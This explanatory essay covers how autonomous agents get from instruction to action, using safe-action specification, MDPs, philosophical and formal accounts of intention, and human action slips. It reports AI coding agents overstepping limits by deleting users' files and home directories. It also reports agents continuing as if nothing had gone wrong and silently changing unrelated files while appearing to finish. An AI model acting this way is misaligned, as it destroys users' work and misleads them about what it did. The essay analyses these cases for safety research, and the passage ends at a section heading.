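# Specifying safe action for autonomous agents

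## From an instruction to an action

An autonomous agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to achieve an objective set by its makers or users. Examples include a self-driving car and a program that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. Such an agent can do a lot of damage that nobody intended. The person may leave something out of the instruction, or the agent may be mistaken about the state of the disk or the road, or type the wrong command. Specifying safe action means stating what the agent should achieve and what it should avoid, in a form that still holds once the agent starts to act.

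The problem is older than today's AI systems. In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagined a "softbot", or software robot, whose user tells it to bring disk use below 90%. It succeeds, but it deletes irreplaceable files without first copying them to tape. Their other example is a construction robot that fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. Weld and Etzioni concluded that some ways of obeying an order are worse than others, and that an agent should sometimes not obey at all. They also sketched a planning method that rejects steps that break a stated prohibition.

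Thirty-two years later, a developer described an agent similar to the softbot. In a now-deleted Reddit post, the developer said that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar reported the post in September 2026 in *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. This is one user's account, and Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, noted that there was no independent confirmation of the number of deleted files.

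InternetUA reported in *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) that the developer had asked the agent to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the original working environment alone. Ten of eleven repair jobs went well. The eleventh was to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the project for testing. According to Antipov, the agent found that the existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old mirror. The mirror contained 614 Windows directory junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another place on the disk. SC Media UK explained in *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* that the agent mistook them for real folders, and the cleanup followed them into the live project. The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The script also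 deleted files from the folder where Git, a program that records a project's versions, keeps its history. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere.

The softbot's user never mentioned the precious files, whereas the developer, by this account, had explicitly told the agent to leave the originals alone. Because similar losses came about in such different ways, it helps to examine the steps between an instruction and an action separately.

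### The chain

Getting from an instruction to an action involves setting an objective, predicting effects, and making a plan. Correction follows the action if something has gone wrong. Any of these steps can fail even when the others work.

The instruction is what the person says or types. The person's intent is what they want done, and the authorization is what they have allowed the agent to do on their behalf. The instruction can leave out parts of both. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety document for a coding model, warns that a simple request such as "clean the folder" can mask commands that destroy data. Someone who types that probably wants to remove the clutter and keep their work, but they haven't said to keep the work.

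The objective is the written or encoded goal that the agent works toward. A constraint is a limit on what the agent may do or cause, separate from any score for success. Together, the objective and constraints form the specification, which is everything the agent has been told about what to achieve and what to avoid. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) draws a similar distinction between transient goals, which an agent reaches and sets aside (parking the car), and invariant goals, which it must maintain the whole time (not hitting anything). An agent needs transient goals to accomplish anything and invariant goals to avoid causing harm along the way. For example, an agent given only the transient goal "disk use below 90%" could delete the user's only copy of a thesis and still meet the goal.

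Next the agent has to predict what its actions would change. Weld and Etzioni assumed, as was standard in planning research at the time, that the agent knows the initial state of the world completely and correctly, that nothing but the agent changes that world, and that every action has exactly predictable effects. These assumptions do not always hold in real surroundings. A self-driving car, as Sifakis points out, controls its own speed and steering but not pedestrians or the weather. The first assumption seems to have failed for the coding agent, which was wrong about what was on the disk. The loss of the live files was a side effect, meaning a result of an action that was not part of the reason for taking it.

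A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent expects to reach the objective. Some agents instead follow a policy, which is a rule, often learned, that gives the action for each situation. A plan can be bad even if every step looks sensible alone. Copying old drafts to tape and deleting them from the disk are both reasonable steps, but an agent that deletes first has nothing left to copy.

Then the agent acts, and its action may differ from the plan. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in a handful of cases when it ran with full access and without a sandbox, a barrier that limits which files a program can touch. The model tried to overwrite a variable for a temporary directory and accidentally wiped the user's home directory. OpenAI called this "an honest mistake". Psychologists who study human error would more likely call it a slip, an action carried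 out wrongly. They use "mistake" for a plan that was itself wrong and "lapse" for a forgotten step or aim. Designers can add an action filter at this stage to check each proposed action and block or change it if it is unsafe. Shields and barrier functions are examples.

The remaining option is correction, which means noticing the damage, stopping it and undoing as much as possible. A system may have a fallback action, such as halting or pulling over, for when it judges that it cannot safely continue. In the developer's story, the agent noticed the damage and told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something, but the script had already finished. Correction can also make things worse. Tom's Hardware, in *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, reported a case in which the model mistook the user's home directory for a temporary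 backup and wiped it to undo an error.

### The disk example in numbers

Researchers usually write problems like the softbot's as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of acting step by step. It has four ingredients:

- a set *S* of states, the situations the agent can be in
- a set *A* of actions
- transition probabilities *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′
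- a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), which scores each such step with a number

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. Anything from the past that still matters, such as whether a backup exists, therefore has to be part of the state. A policy π picks an action in every state, and the agent looks for the policy that makes the expected total reward as large as possible:

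E[ *R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ + … ]

Here *R*₀ is the reward at the first step, *R*₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A small version of the softbot's problem fits this model. The agent starts in a state where the disk is more than 90% full. It can delete old files immediately or back them up before deleting them (treated here as a single action). Either action frees space and leads to one of two states: every irreplaceable file survives, or at least one is gone. Deleting immediately is worth 10, while backing up first is worth only 6 because it takes time and storage. These values and the probabilities in the table are invented for illustration.

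| Action | Worth | Chance of losing an irreplaceable file | Expected reward if a lost file costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 10 | 0.2 | 10 − 0.2 × 50 = 0 |
| Back up first | 6 | 0.01 | 6 − 0.01 × 50 = 5.5 |

If the reward function has no penalty for lost files, the agent compares 10 with 6 and deletes at once, which is the better choice under that reward function. With a penalty of 50 for a lost file, it compares 0 with 5.5 and makes the backup. The designer could also leave the rewards alone and limit the chance of losing a file. Any limit of at least 0.01 but below 0.2 rules out deleting at once and still permits the backup.

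All this assumes that the agent knows the probabilities. An agent that learns by trial and error may have to lose some files to learn that deletion loses them. Safe reinforcement learning refers to methods that let an agent learn this way while respecting constraints during training, in use, or both.

### Where the fault lies

The same example shows how a wrong specification differs from poor competence and from wrong execution. The specification is wrong if the rewards and constraints fail to express what the person wanted, for example by setting no penalty for lost files. A more skillful agent would not help in this case, because deleting immediately is the best way to score.

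Competence is poor if the agent cannot predict effects well enough or cannot find a good plan. Suppose the reward function correctly subtracts 50 for a lost file, but the agent believes that deleting at once loses a file with probability 0.001, when the true probability is 0.2. It expects a reward of 10 − 0.001 × 50 = 9.95, so it deletes at once. Execution is wrong if the agent decides to make the backup but then issues a command that does something else.

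A rough test is to ask whether an agent with perfect knowledge and flawless execution would still cause the harm. The softbot could, since nothing in its order protects the files. The coding agent would not, at least if the developer's account is right, because an agent that understood junctions and followed the instruction would have left the live files alone. The script appears to have run as written, so this looks more like poor competence than wrong execution. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, though, because one could also blame the specification. The request to spare the originals existed only as words, and nothing in the system enforced it.

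Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) made an influential earlier attempt to sort such failures in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They grouped accidents by where in the design process they begin, using a fictional office-cleaning robot as the example. In the first group, the designer writes down the wrong objective. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker, or switch off its own vision so that it finds no messes. In the second, the designer knows the right objective, or can at least ask a person, but checking often is impractical. The robot should treat a stray candy wrapper differently from a stray phone, but it cannot ask about every object on the floor. In the third, the objective is correct, but the system learned from too little or poorly chosen data, or its model is too crude. The robot might try a wet mop on an electrical outlet, or carry habits from the office to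 a factory floor where they are dangerous. Amodei and colleagues included implementation errors in their definition of an accident, but none of their three groups clearly covers an agent that knows what to do and types the wrong thing.

More recent evidence suggests that real cases fall on all sides of these lines. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of AI agents misusing their access to files. In 130 of them the model took an action that did not match what the user wanted, and the researchers sorted these further, with some overlap:

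- In 76 reports the model pursued the wrong goal. One agent deleted files when the user had asked it to archive them.
- In 50 it went beyond the scope of the task. One was supposed to delete only the files it had created and deleted all the project's code.
- In 27 it used a tool incorrectly. One tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the home directory, for which that character is shorthand.

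The last group is mostly wrong execution. The first is harder to place. "Archive" is a good instruction, so the failure seems to occur when the language model turns the instruction into an objective, a step that no designer writes down. Zhong and colleagues also found failures in the surrounding software, which executes the model's commands and is supposed to guard against bad ones, in 218 of the 290 reports.

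Correction often failed too. In reports that showed how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases. In those that showed whether recovery was possible, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent. These figures come from published incidents and demonstrated attacks, so they are weak evidence of how often agents cause harm in ordinary use, and spectacular losses are probably overrepresented.

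Controlled tests give a better idea of frequency. In the worst result from the benchmark *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), coding agents changed unrelated files in 21.5% of file-management tasks while still appearing to complete the work. A test that checks only whether the task got done can miss this damage.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether the problem shrinks as models become more capable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in coding tasks GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, though still rarely. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the earlier family, to take potentially destructive actions, such as losing data, in realistic browsing and office settings.

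## What counts as an action, and what an agent intends by it

Calling the loss of the live files a side effect assumes that the coding agent ran its script for a reason, to clear away an old copy of the project, and that losing the live files was not part of that reason. Philosophers have long debated what it takes for a person to have a reason for acting, and their answers bear on what designers can usefully specify for agents. A rule such as "never destroy a user's files on purpose" helps only if someone can tell what an agent does on purpose.

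### Acting for a reason

The causal theory, which the philosopher Donald Davidson developed from 1963 onward, is probably the most widely accepted account of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates it with Larry, who goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes Gus will give him one. Larry might also want a cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make the trip sensible, but he went for the haircut. Davidson explains the difference by saying that only the desire for a haircut caused the trip.

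Davidson also held that one action can have many descriptions. With one movement of the hand, someone can flip a switch, turn on the light and unknowingly alert a burglar. The person flips the switch and turns on the light intentionally, but does not alert the burglar intentionally. Alerting the burglar is still something the person does, because the same movement is intentional under another description.

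The coding agent's case looks similar. Running the script, clearing away the old copy and deleting the live project were one act. If a program can do anything on purpose, the agent cleared away the old copy on purpose but deleted the live project unintentionally. So we can't answer "did it mean to do that?" until we know which description of the act "that" refers to.

### The right cause working in the wrong way

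Davidson himself raised the best-known problem for the theory. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused his hands to loosen, yet he did not let go intentionally. In Davidson's other case, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man wanted the death and caused it, but it seems wrong to say that he killed his enemy intentionally.

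Philosophers call these deviant causal chains and have tried to exclude them in several ways. One proposal is that the intention must be the immediate cause of the movement. This excludes the climber's case, because nervousness comes between the intention and the movement. It is less clear whether it excludes the gunman's, since several things must happen between the trigger pull and the death even when the shot goes as planned.

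Other philosophers require that an action respond to feedback. If the climber had really been letting go, he would have opened his hands differently on a stickier rope, and he would have changed what he was doing if he had noticed a safety latch. Because he was startled, his hands would have opened the same way regardless. This requirement seems right for a movement that is still under way, but a shooter can't correct a bullet after it has left the gun.

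Harry Frankfurt's notion of guidance is related but requires less. Frankfurt described a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with the speed and direction and does nothing, but is ready and able to intervene, which is enough for the car to be moving under the driver's guidance. The climber has no such control over his hands, the gunman has none over the pigs, and the coding agent had little over its script once the deleting had begun. On Frankfurt's view, that weakens the claim that the agent guided the deletion, even though the files were still lost.

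Mele and Moser proposed that an intentional action must follow the agent's plan. The gunman planned to kill with a bullet, so a death by stampede doesn't follow his plan. Di Nucci, in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, objects that the plan would need more detail than any real person has in mind. Suppose the plan was to kill by hitting the victim in the chest. The bullet hits the chest, but a bullet-proof vest stops it, and the victim falls on a knife and dies. The plan now needs another clause to exclude the knife, and further cases would require further clauses. Even a complete plan might not be enough. In another of Di Nucci's cases, the bullet follows the exact path the gunman planned, but only because an invisible superhero caught it halfway and steered it there.

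Di Nucci concludes that all these cases lack control, and that no list of mental causes will supply it. I find this more convincing for the climber than for every killing at a distance. A man who deliberately fires into the air to set off the pigs can't control them either. Di Nucci answers that people do not intend results they think unlikely, so a lucky success of that kind would not be intentional. The law takes the opposite view. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, cites an assassin who fires from so far away that a hit is improbable, and hits. The law should treat the shooting as intended, since otherwise people could attempt long shots with impunity. Philosophers have not agreed on a solution to deviance, and anyone who writes a formal test for software faces the same problem.

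### The list and the record

Elizabeth Anscombe, a British philosopher, began from what people know about their own actions. In *Intention* (1957) she imagined a man moving his arm up and down. Asked why, he says he is working a pump. Asked why he is doing that, he says he is pumping water. Asked why again, he says the water is poisoned and he wants to kill the people in the house. Each answer gives a description under which he is acting intentionally. If he had replied that he was not aware of pumping water, he would not have been pumping it intentionally. Anscombe called the man's knowledge of what he is doing practical knowledge. Unlike a bystander, he does not have to watch his arm to find out what he is doing.

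Her example of a shopping list shows how this differs from ordinary knowledge. A man walks round a town buying what is on his list, while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists should match at the end. If the man's list says butter but he buys margarine, the mistake is in his performance, and it would be absurd to correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record.

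An agent that writes a plan and keeps a log records both what it intends to do and what it did. Nothing suggests that the coding agent's log of deleted files was wrong, but the deletions did not match its plan, which covered only the old copy. Whoever checks such an agent needs the plan as well as the log, because a log can be accurate even when the actions it records were disastrous.

Anscombe's stronger claim, that people always know what they are intentionally doing, is harder to defend. Davidson's counterexample is a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. He doesn't know whether the tenth is legible, but if it is, he made it intentionally. Requiring an agent to know that it is succeeding therefore seems too strict, whether the agent is a person or software.

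### Intentions as commitments

Most of Davidson's examples are actions that take only a moment. Michael Bratman, whose main book on the subject appeared in 1987, was more interested in actions that take planning. Suppose someone has a week's vacation and likes Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach equally. Their desires and beliefs don't determine where to go. Once they form the intention to go to Daytona Beach, they can stop deliberating. The intention also guides later decisions, such as how long to stay and which hotel to book. It can only do this if it is fairly stable, because there is no point in booking a hotel for a trip one expects to cancel.

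An intention in Bratman's sense also narrows later choices. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes a committed agent as filtering its options through the commitment rather than reconsidering everything at each moment. Someone committed to going to Daytona Beach no longer considers job interviews in Poughkeepsie that week. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adds, from the same tradition, that agents track whether their attempts are succeeding and need not intend all the side effects they expect. A person who walks to the fridge for the last slice of cake may foresee that someone else will go without, but does not intend that.

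Computer scientists turned this into software. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) program stores its beliefs, goals, and commitments separately. It repeatedly updates its beliefs from new observations, lists the goals it could pursue, drops any that clash with existing commitments, chooses a plan for one of the rest, and carries out a step. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque formalized the idea in logic in 1990, describing intention as choice with commitment.

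Designers have to decide how firm the commitment should be. A program that reconsiders after every step may never finish anything, but one that never reconsiders will go on deleting a folder even after the user has started saving new work in it.

BDI systems are attractive for safety because an engineer can read their stored intentions. Trained neural networks have no such store, or at least no labelled one. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, point out that BDI systems usually treat intention as a basic ingredient that needs no definition, and that they do not combine easily with statistical learning. To find out what a learned policy intends, we need a definition that doesn't rely on someone having written the intention down. However, Shoham and Leyton-Brown call the attempt to define intention "the road to hell" in their standard textbook on multiagent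 systems, according to the thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025).

### How much an agent needs

Whether software has intentions to define depends on what one requires of an agent, and authors require very different things. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, reviewed 33 philosophy papers on the ethics of AI agents and warn software engineers that the word "agent" has two uses. In engineering it is a technical term for programs that pursue tasks with some independence, while in philosophy it concerns the capacity to act, usually to act intentionally.

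The technical use of "agent" can demand very little. In an older definition by Wooldridge and Jennings, a "weak" agent runs without constant supervision, communicates with people, reacts to its surroundings and takes some initiative toward goals. A "strong" one also has states such as knowledge, beliefs, intentions and obligations. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, think AI researchers were wrong to settle for the weak version. A robot can be highly independent on a tidy factory floor and helpless in a public square, so independence alone is little evidence of agency. They propose three criteria modeled on Davidson: the agent acts on its own beliefs and desires, its actions follow rationally from its understanding of the world, and an observer can trace the action back to those inner states.

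Their own software meets the criteria, but more or less by construction, since it contains a probability distribution that they describe as belief-like and a set of preferences that they describe as desire-like. In a small maze with cheese, an electric shock and a cue, they altered the program's internal model to produce versions with no agency, intermediate agency and high agency. They measured agency by how much the program's actions could influence what it would observe next. This measure is useful for grading programs whose internals can be inspected, but a skeptic can still ask why a stored preference should count as wanting something.

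Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, defend a much more generous view of intention, one that could include model-free reinforcement learners. Such a learner finds out by trial and error which action earns reward in each situation. After training, it looks the action up without predicting any consequences. They compare this to habit. People do many things intentionally without deliberating, as Davidson himself accepted, so the absence of planning should not rule out intention. They also cite a legal definition on which a person intends an outcome if they want it, believe the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A reward function could take the place of wanting.

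The belief is harder to find, because a learned table of which actions lead to reward does not contain the information that deleting leads to a lost file. Ashton and Franklin raise another objection: the law excuses people who act in their sleep, and one could argue that looking up an action in a table is closer to sleepwalking than to habit. The analogy with habit is also incomplete because Markus Schlosser, the philosopher they rely on, holds that habitual acts are intentional only in virtue of a relevant intention the person consciously formed at some point. As far as anyone knows, a reinforcement learner never formed one. So the argument shows that intention does not need deliberation on every occasion, but not that it needs none at all.

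Language models differ in that they can write out a plan, give reasons for it and revise it. Ward and colleagues argued that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, adapted to so many kinds of task that one could reasonably treat it as an agent with intentions. They also cite Murray Shanahan's warning that words like "believes" and "intends" can lead people to imagine a human mind behind the text. Even with that caution, the words can still help predict what an agent will do. An agent that intends to reduce disk use will presumably try another method if the first one fails, while an agent that is only repeating a familiar command will not.

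I think the weak definition is enough for preventing damage, because the construction robot leaves its steamroller on the highway whether or not it acts for reasons. The stronger notions matter when someone wants to know which results the system will keep pursuing once conditions change, and one can test this.

### A test for intention

The test is, roughly, whether the agent would still have a reason to act if the outcome were certain to happen anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, illustrate it with Louis, who plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus is going to have lunch with Sibella. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance. Louis would not plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, but he still would if Sibella were. He therefore intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

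The simple version fails when Louis wants both deaths. If either one were going to happen anyway, he would still have enough reason to act, so he would seem to intend neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for a set of outcomes that would make the act pointless if they were all certain anyway. They require the set to be as small as possible so that it doesn't also include a bystander's death.

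Ward and colleagues build on this. They draw the situation as a causal diagram containing the agent's decision, the chance events and the agent's utility, which is the score it tries to maximize. A *setting* is one complete way for chance to turn out. Let EU(π) be the expected utility of the policy π that the agent follows, and let π̂ be another policy it could have followed. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes O in a setting *e* if there is a set of outcomes Y, and a set of settings W for them, such that:

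1. O is part of Y, and *e* is one of the settings in W for the outcomes O.
2. EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂ ; Y ← Y(π) in W).
3. For every smaller choice Y′ or W′, the inequality fails: EU(π) > EU(π̂ ; Y′ ← Y′(π) in W′).

The arrow means "fixed at the value it would have had under π". The inequality holds if the agent would do at least as well by switching to the other policy, provided that it got the outcomes Y anyway. The third condition is minimality. For example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and no single one of these would be enough to make her give. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list. The smallest set of outcomes that would make her keep her money, if she got them without giving, includes all three benefits but not the mailing list.

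Ward and colleagues' definition of intention omits a faulty condition in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier one, which says that an agent intends a particular result only if no other result the action could produce would be better for the agent. Suppose that deleting old files usually brings disk use down to 85% and occasionally to 60%, which scores higher. Under the earlier definition, an agent that ends up at 85% did not intend that result, even though it deleted the files only to get below 90%.

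Ward and colleagues' own example is a recommendation algorithm that earns utility when the user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the algorithm but doesn't depend on what it recommends. Under the older definition, this is the only case in which the algorithm intends the user to watch. Under the new definition, the algorithm never intends the user to watch in this case. The user would have "watched" under any policy, so guaranteeing that outcome changes nothing, and minimality removes that setting. Ward and colleagues also proved that an agent can intentionally cause only what its decision actually causes, according to its own model of the world.

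The disk example shows how the calculation works. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent scores 10 if disk use falls below 90% and loses 1 for the effort of deleting. To leave out chance, suppose also that deletion is certain to free the space and to destroy a file that has no copy. The reward function has no penalty for destroying the file.

| What is certain to happen anyway | Score for deleting | Score for doing nothing |
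|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 0 |
| Disk use falls below 90% | 9 | 10 |
| The file is lost | 9 | 0 |
| Both | 9 | 10 |

If low disk use is certain, doing nothing scores 10 and deleting scores 9, so the agent stops deleting, which means it intended low disk use. If the loss of the file is certain, doing nothing still scores 0, so the agent deletes as before, which means the loss was a side effect. The pair in the last row also satisfies the inequality, but it is not minimal, because low disk use satisfies it alone. The loss would still be a side effect if the agent were penalized 5 for it, because deleting would score 4 and doing nothing while the file vanished anyway would score −5.

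Whether the agent intends an outcome depends on the causal diagram. Suppose that one enormous file fills the disk. Removing it is now a means to the end, so the agent intends to remove it, and would leave the disk alone if somebody else were certain to do so. The agent still does not intend to destroy the only copy of the data, because it would delete the file even if a fault were certain to scramble the contents without freeing any space. This matches Davidson's point that an action can be intentional under one description and not under another.

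What an agent intends also depends on the alternative its act is compared with. If the alternative is doing nothing, the agent deletes to free space, but if the alternative is backing up first, which frees the same space, the agent deletes at once to save time and storage. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed this and let the analyst choose the set of alternatives, and Ward and colleagues keep this approach. I don't see a way to avoid the dependence, since people's reasons vary with the alternatives too, but it means that two careful analysts could reach different verdicts about the same act.

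These accounts only partly solve the problem of deviant chains. Ward and colleagues discuss a case in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, gets so nervous that he loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not believe that the pedestrian was his uncle, so the death was not intentional. The death caused by the stampeding pigs also seems unintentional, because the pigs formed no part of the gunman's model. The climber is a harder case. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would say that he had no alternative at the moment his hands opened, and that an action without alternatives is never intended. That may be right, but someone had to decide that letting go was not a choice before applying the formula. Someone would likewise have to decide beforehand whether an agent that types the wrong command chose to do so, because the test starts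 from the policy the agent chose and does not cover slips in carrying it out.

### Trying it on real systems

Applying the definition requires knowing the agent's own model of the world and its utility, and nobody can simply read those out of a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioral version, in which one fixes the outcome in the real environment and watches whether the agent changes what it does. They proved that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every such intervention and departs from its baseline only for strictly more utility. Real systems meet these conditions only approximately at best.

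Ward and colleagues first applied the definition to CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. In the standard game, the coin is always at the far right of the level. Earlier researchers had found that an agent trained this way learned to run to the right-hand end and ignored the coin when they put it elsewhere. With the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its route, so it did intend to get the coin. Ward and colleagues could not check every combination of outcomes, as the definition requires, so they showed only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself for the first agent's behavior.

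The tests on GPT-4 are now mostly of historical interest, but their weaknesses apply to newer models too. When a user described a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues took this change as evidence that it intended the user to get help. In another test, they instructed the model to get the user to say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but continued if the user said "apple". When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey", as one would expect if it intended this as a means to "banana".

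The test gave the wrong result in the translation case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had been translating in order to teach the user to make explosives. A likelier explanation, which Ward and colleagues also give, is that the model did not connect the French text with C-4 until the user named it. They also suggest that the mention of C-4 may have led the model to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. Under either explanation, the added sentence did more than make it certain that the user would know how to make C-4.

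This is a problem for any test that works by adding words to a prompt. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment on how far one sentence can redirect a model. The researchers took 240 partly finished stretches of a model's reasoning about moves on a grid and added one sentence to each, saying either that the runner-up move was correct, that the current favorite was correct, or nothing about any move. The less confident the model was in its current choice, the more susceptible it was to the sentence favoring the runner-up (rank correlation −0.42). Much of that association was due to how far the reasoning had progressed, and the correlation shrank to −0.18 after controlling for this. The researchers added these sentences to the model's own reasoning, so the result does not carry over directly to remarks by a user. But it suggests that intention tests should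 include a neutral sentence of similar form, as this experiment did and the GPT-4 demonstrations did not.

Later work has gone in several directions. *Towards Responsible AI* stays with Markov decision processes and asks how much the agent did to bring an outcome about, compared with the most and the least it could have done. If P(π) is the probability of the outcome under the agent's policy, its "intention quotient" is

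(P(π) − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The denominator serves as a score for agency, because an agent that can barely affect an outcome gives little evidence of whether it intended that outcome. When the score is low, the method uses counterfactual variations of the scene. The method is easier to compute than Ward and colleagues' test and needs no guess about utility, but it is worse at separating aims from side effects. An agent that deletes the file immediately makes its loss as probable as it could be, so the quotient for the loss is 1, the same as for low disk use.

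Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose rating whole systems instead. Evaluators would score purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence from 0 to 4 each, and the average would determine how closely people should supervise the system. Nobody has yet tried this in practice, and it is not meant to settle what a system intended by a particular act. It does highlight that designers have some control, since they can choose whether to give an agent a longer memory or more freedom to start its own tasks, both of which make its behavior more like intentional action. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) keeps Ward and colleagues' definition but applies it to how a system is built, asking whether it was designed in order to cause some outcome. This is probably a sounder use of the definition, since there is less doubt that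 designers have reasons than that AI systems do.

### Harm that the agent did not intend

Even a perfect test for intention would leave most of the danger in place. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) describes a man who puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. He does not want the passengers to die. He would not plant the bomb if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still plant it if the passengers were going to die anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition and the test of Ward and colleagues both imply that he does not intend to kill anyone.

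In England and Wales, a jury may find that an owner who plants a bomb for the insurance money intended the passengers' deaths, even if they were not his aim, provided they were virtually certain and he knew it. Lawyers call this oblique intent. Ashton's formula for it counts a side effect as intended if its probability is above some threshold, either given the act or given that the act achieves its aim. The second condition covers acts that are unlikely to succeed. A bomb with a 1.5% chance of going off will probably kill nobody, but if the owner gets his insurance money, the passengers will have died.

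Even this would miss the cases that started the discussion. In the original disk example, deleting at once had a 0.2 chance of losing an irreplaceable file, which is far from virtual certainty. A person who knowingly took such a risk without good reason would be reckless. The coding agent apparently did not know there was a risk. For people, the law has the category of negligence, which concerns what a reasonable person would have foreseen. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make a similar allowance when they discuss blame. A doctor who never read the warnings about a drug is still to blame, even if they sincerely believed it was harmless.

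Ashton expects algorithms to do harm more often as a side effect than as an aim, because they pursue one outcome single-mindedly and lack common sense. This fits a result by Ward and colleagues, who proved that an agent can intend an outcome only if the causal diagram has a path from its decision through that outcome to its utility. If losing a file does not affect the agent's utility, there is no such path, so the agent cannot intend the loss and has no reason to avoid it. A rule against destroying files on purpose would not have stopped the softbot or the coding agent, and bombing the plane would not break a rule against killing passengers on purpose.

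## How people's planned actions go wrong

People also do things they never intended, and psychologists have been collecting examples since the 1890s. The early collections were mostly slips of the tongue. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) examined roughly 1,000 incidents from everyday actions, 200 of them from Norman's own collection. Anscombe's shopper, who has butter on his list but buys margarine, is another example of an action slip.

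### Where slips come from

Norman defined a slip as an action other than the one the person intended, excluding errors that come from bad goals or decisions. He explained slips with *schemas*, organized units of memory that can each control a behavior, such as pouring or braking. The intention is the highest-level schema. It activates the schemas for the parts of the task, and each of those takes control when circumstances match its trigger conditions. Slips can arise at three points in this process.

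| Where it goes wrong | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the intention | The person misjudges the situation (mode error) | Picking up the office phone and bellowing "Come in" |
| | The intended act is too vaguely specified (description error) | Throwing a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket |
| Activating schemas | A stronger habit takes over (capture error) | Going to the bedroom to change for dinner and getting into bed |
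| | Something in view prompts the wrong act | Dialing the number on the door instead of the phone number |
| | The intention fades | Staring into the refrigerator and wondering why |
| Triggering schemas | An act comes out at the wrong moment | A runner counting steps answers "Good morning" with "Thirty-three" |
| | An act never starts | Thinking of asking for more coffee, then complaining that there is none |

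Many of the incidents fit more than one row. Observers record some kinds of error more readily than others, so the collection can't show how common each kind is. Norman gave no percentages for this reason.

Mode errors can be very destructive. In one experimental text editor, a user who typed the word "edit" while the program was in command mode lost the whole manuscript and the ability to undo. The typing was correct for the situation the user had in mind. The coding agent that mistook directory junctions for ordinary folders made a similar error.

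Norman also asked why people catch some slips and miss others. A van driver wanted his passenger to adjust the mirror but said "window", and repeated the request several times as the passenger grew more confused. Norman's explanation is that the driver was checking whether he had pronounced "window" properly, which he had. An intention like "drive home" is too abstract to compare directly with a movement of the hands, so people need separate checks at each level in between. A check at one level can't reveal a mistake made at a higher level, such as a wrong aim behind correctly chosen words.

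### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

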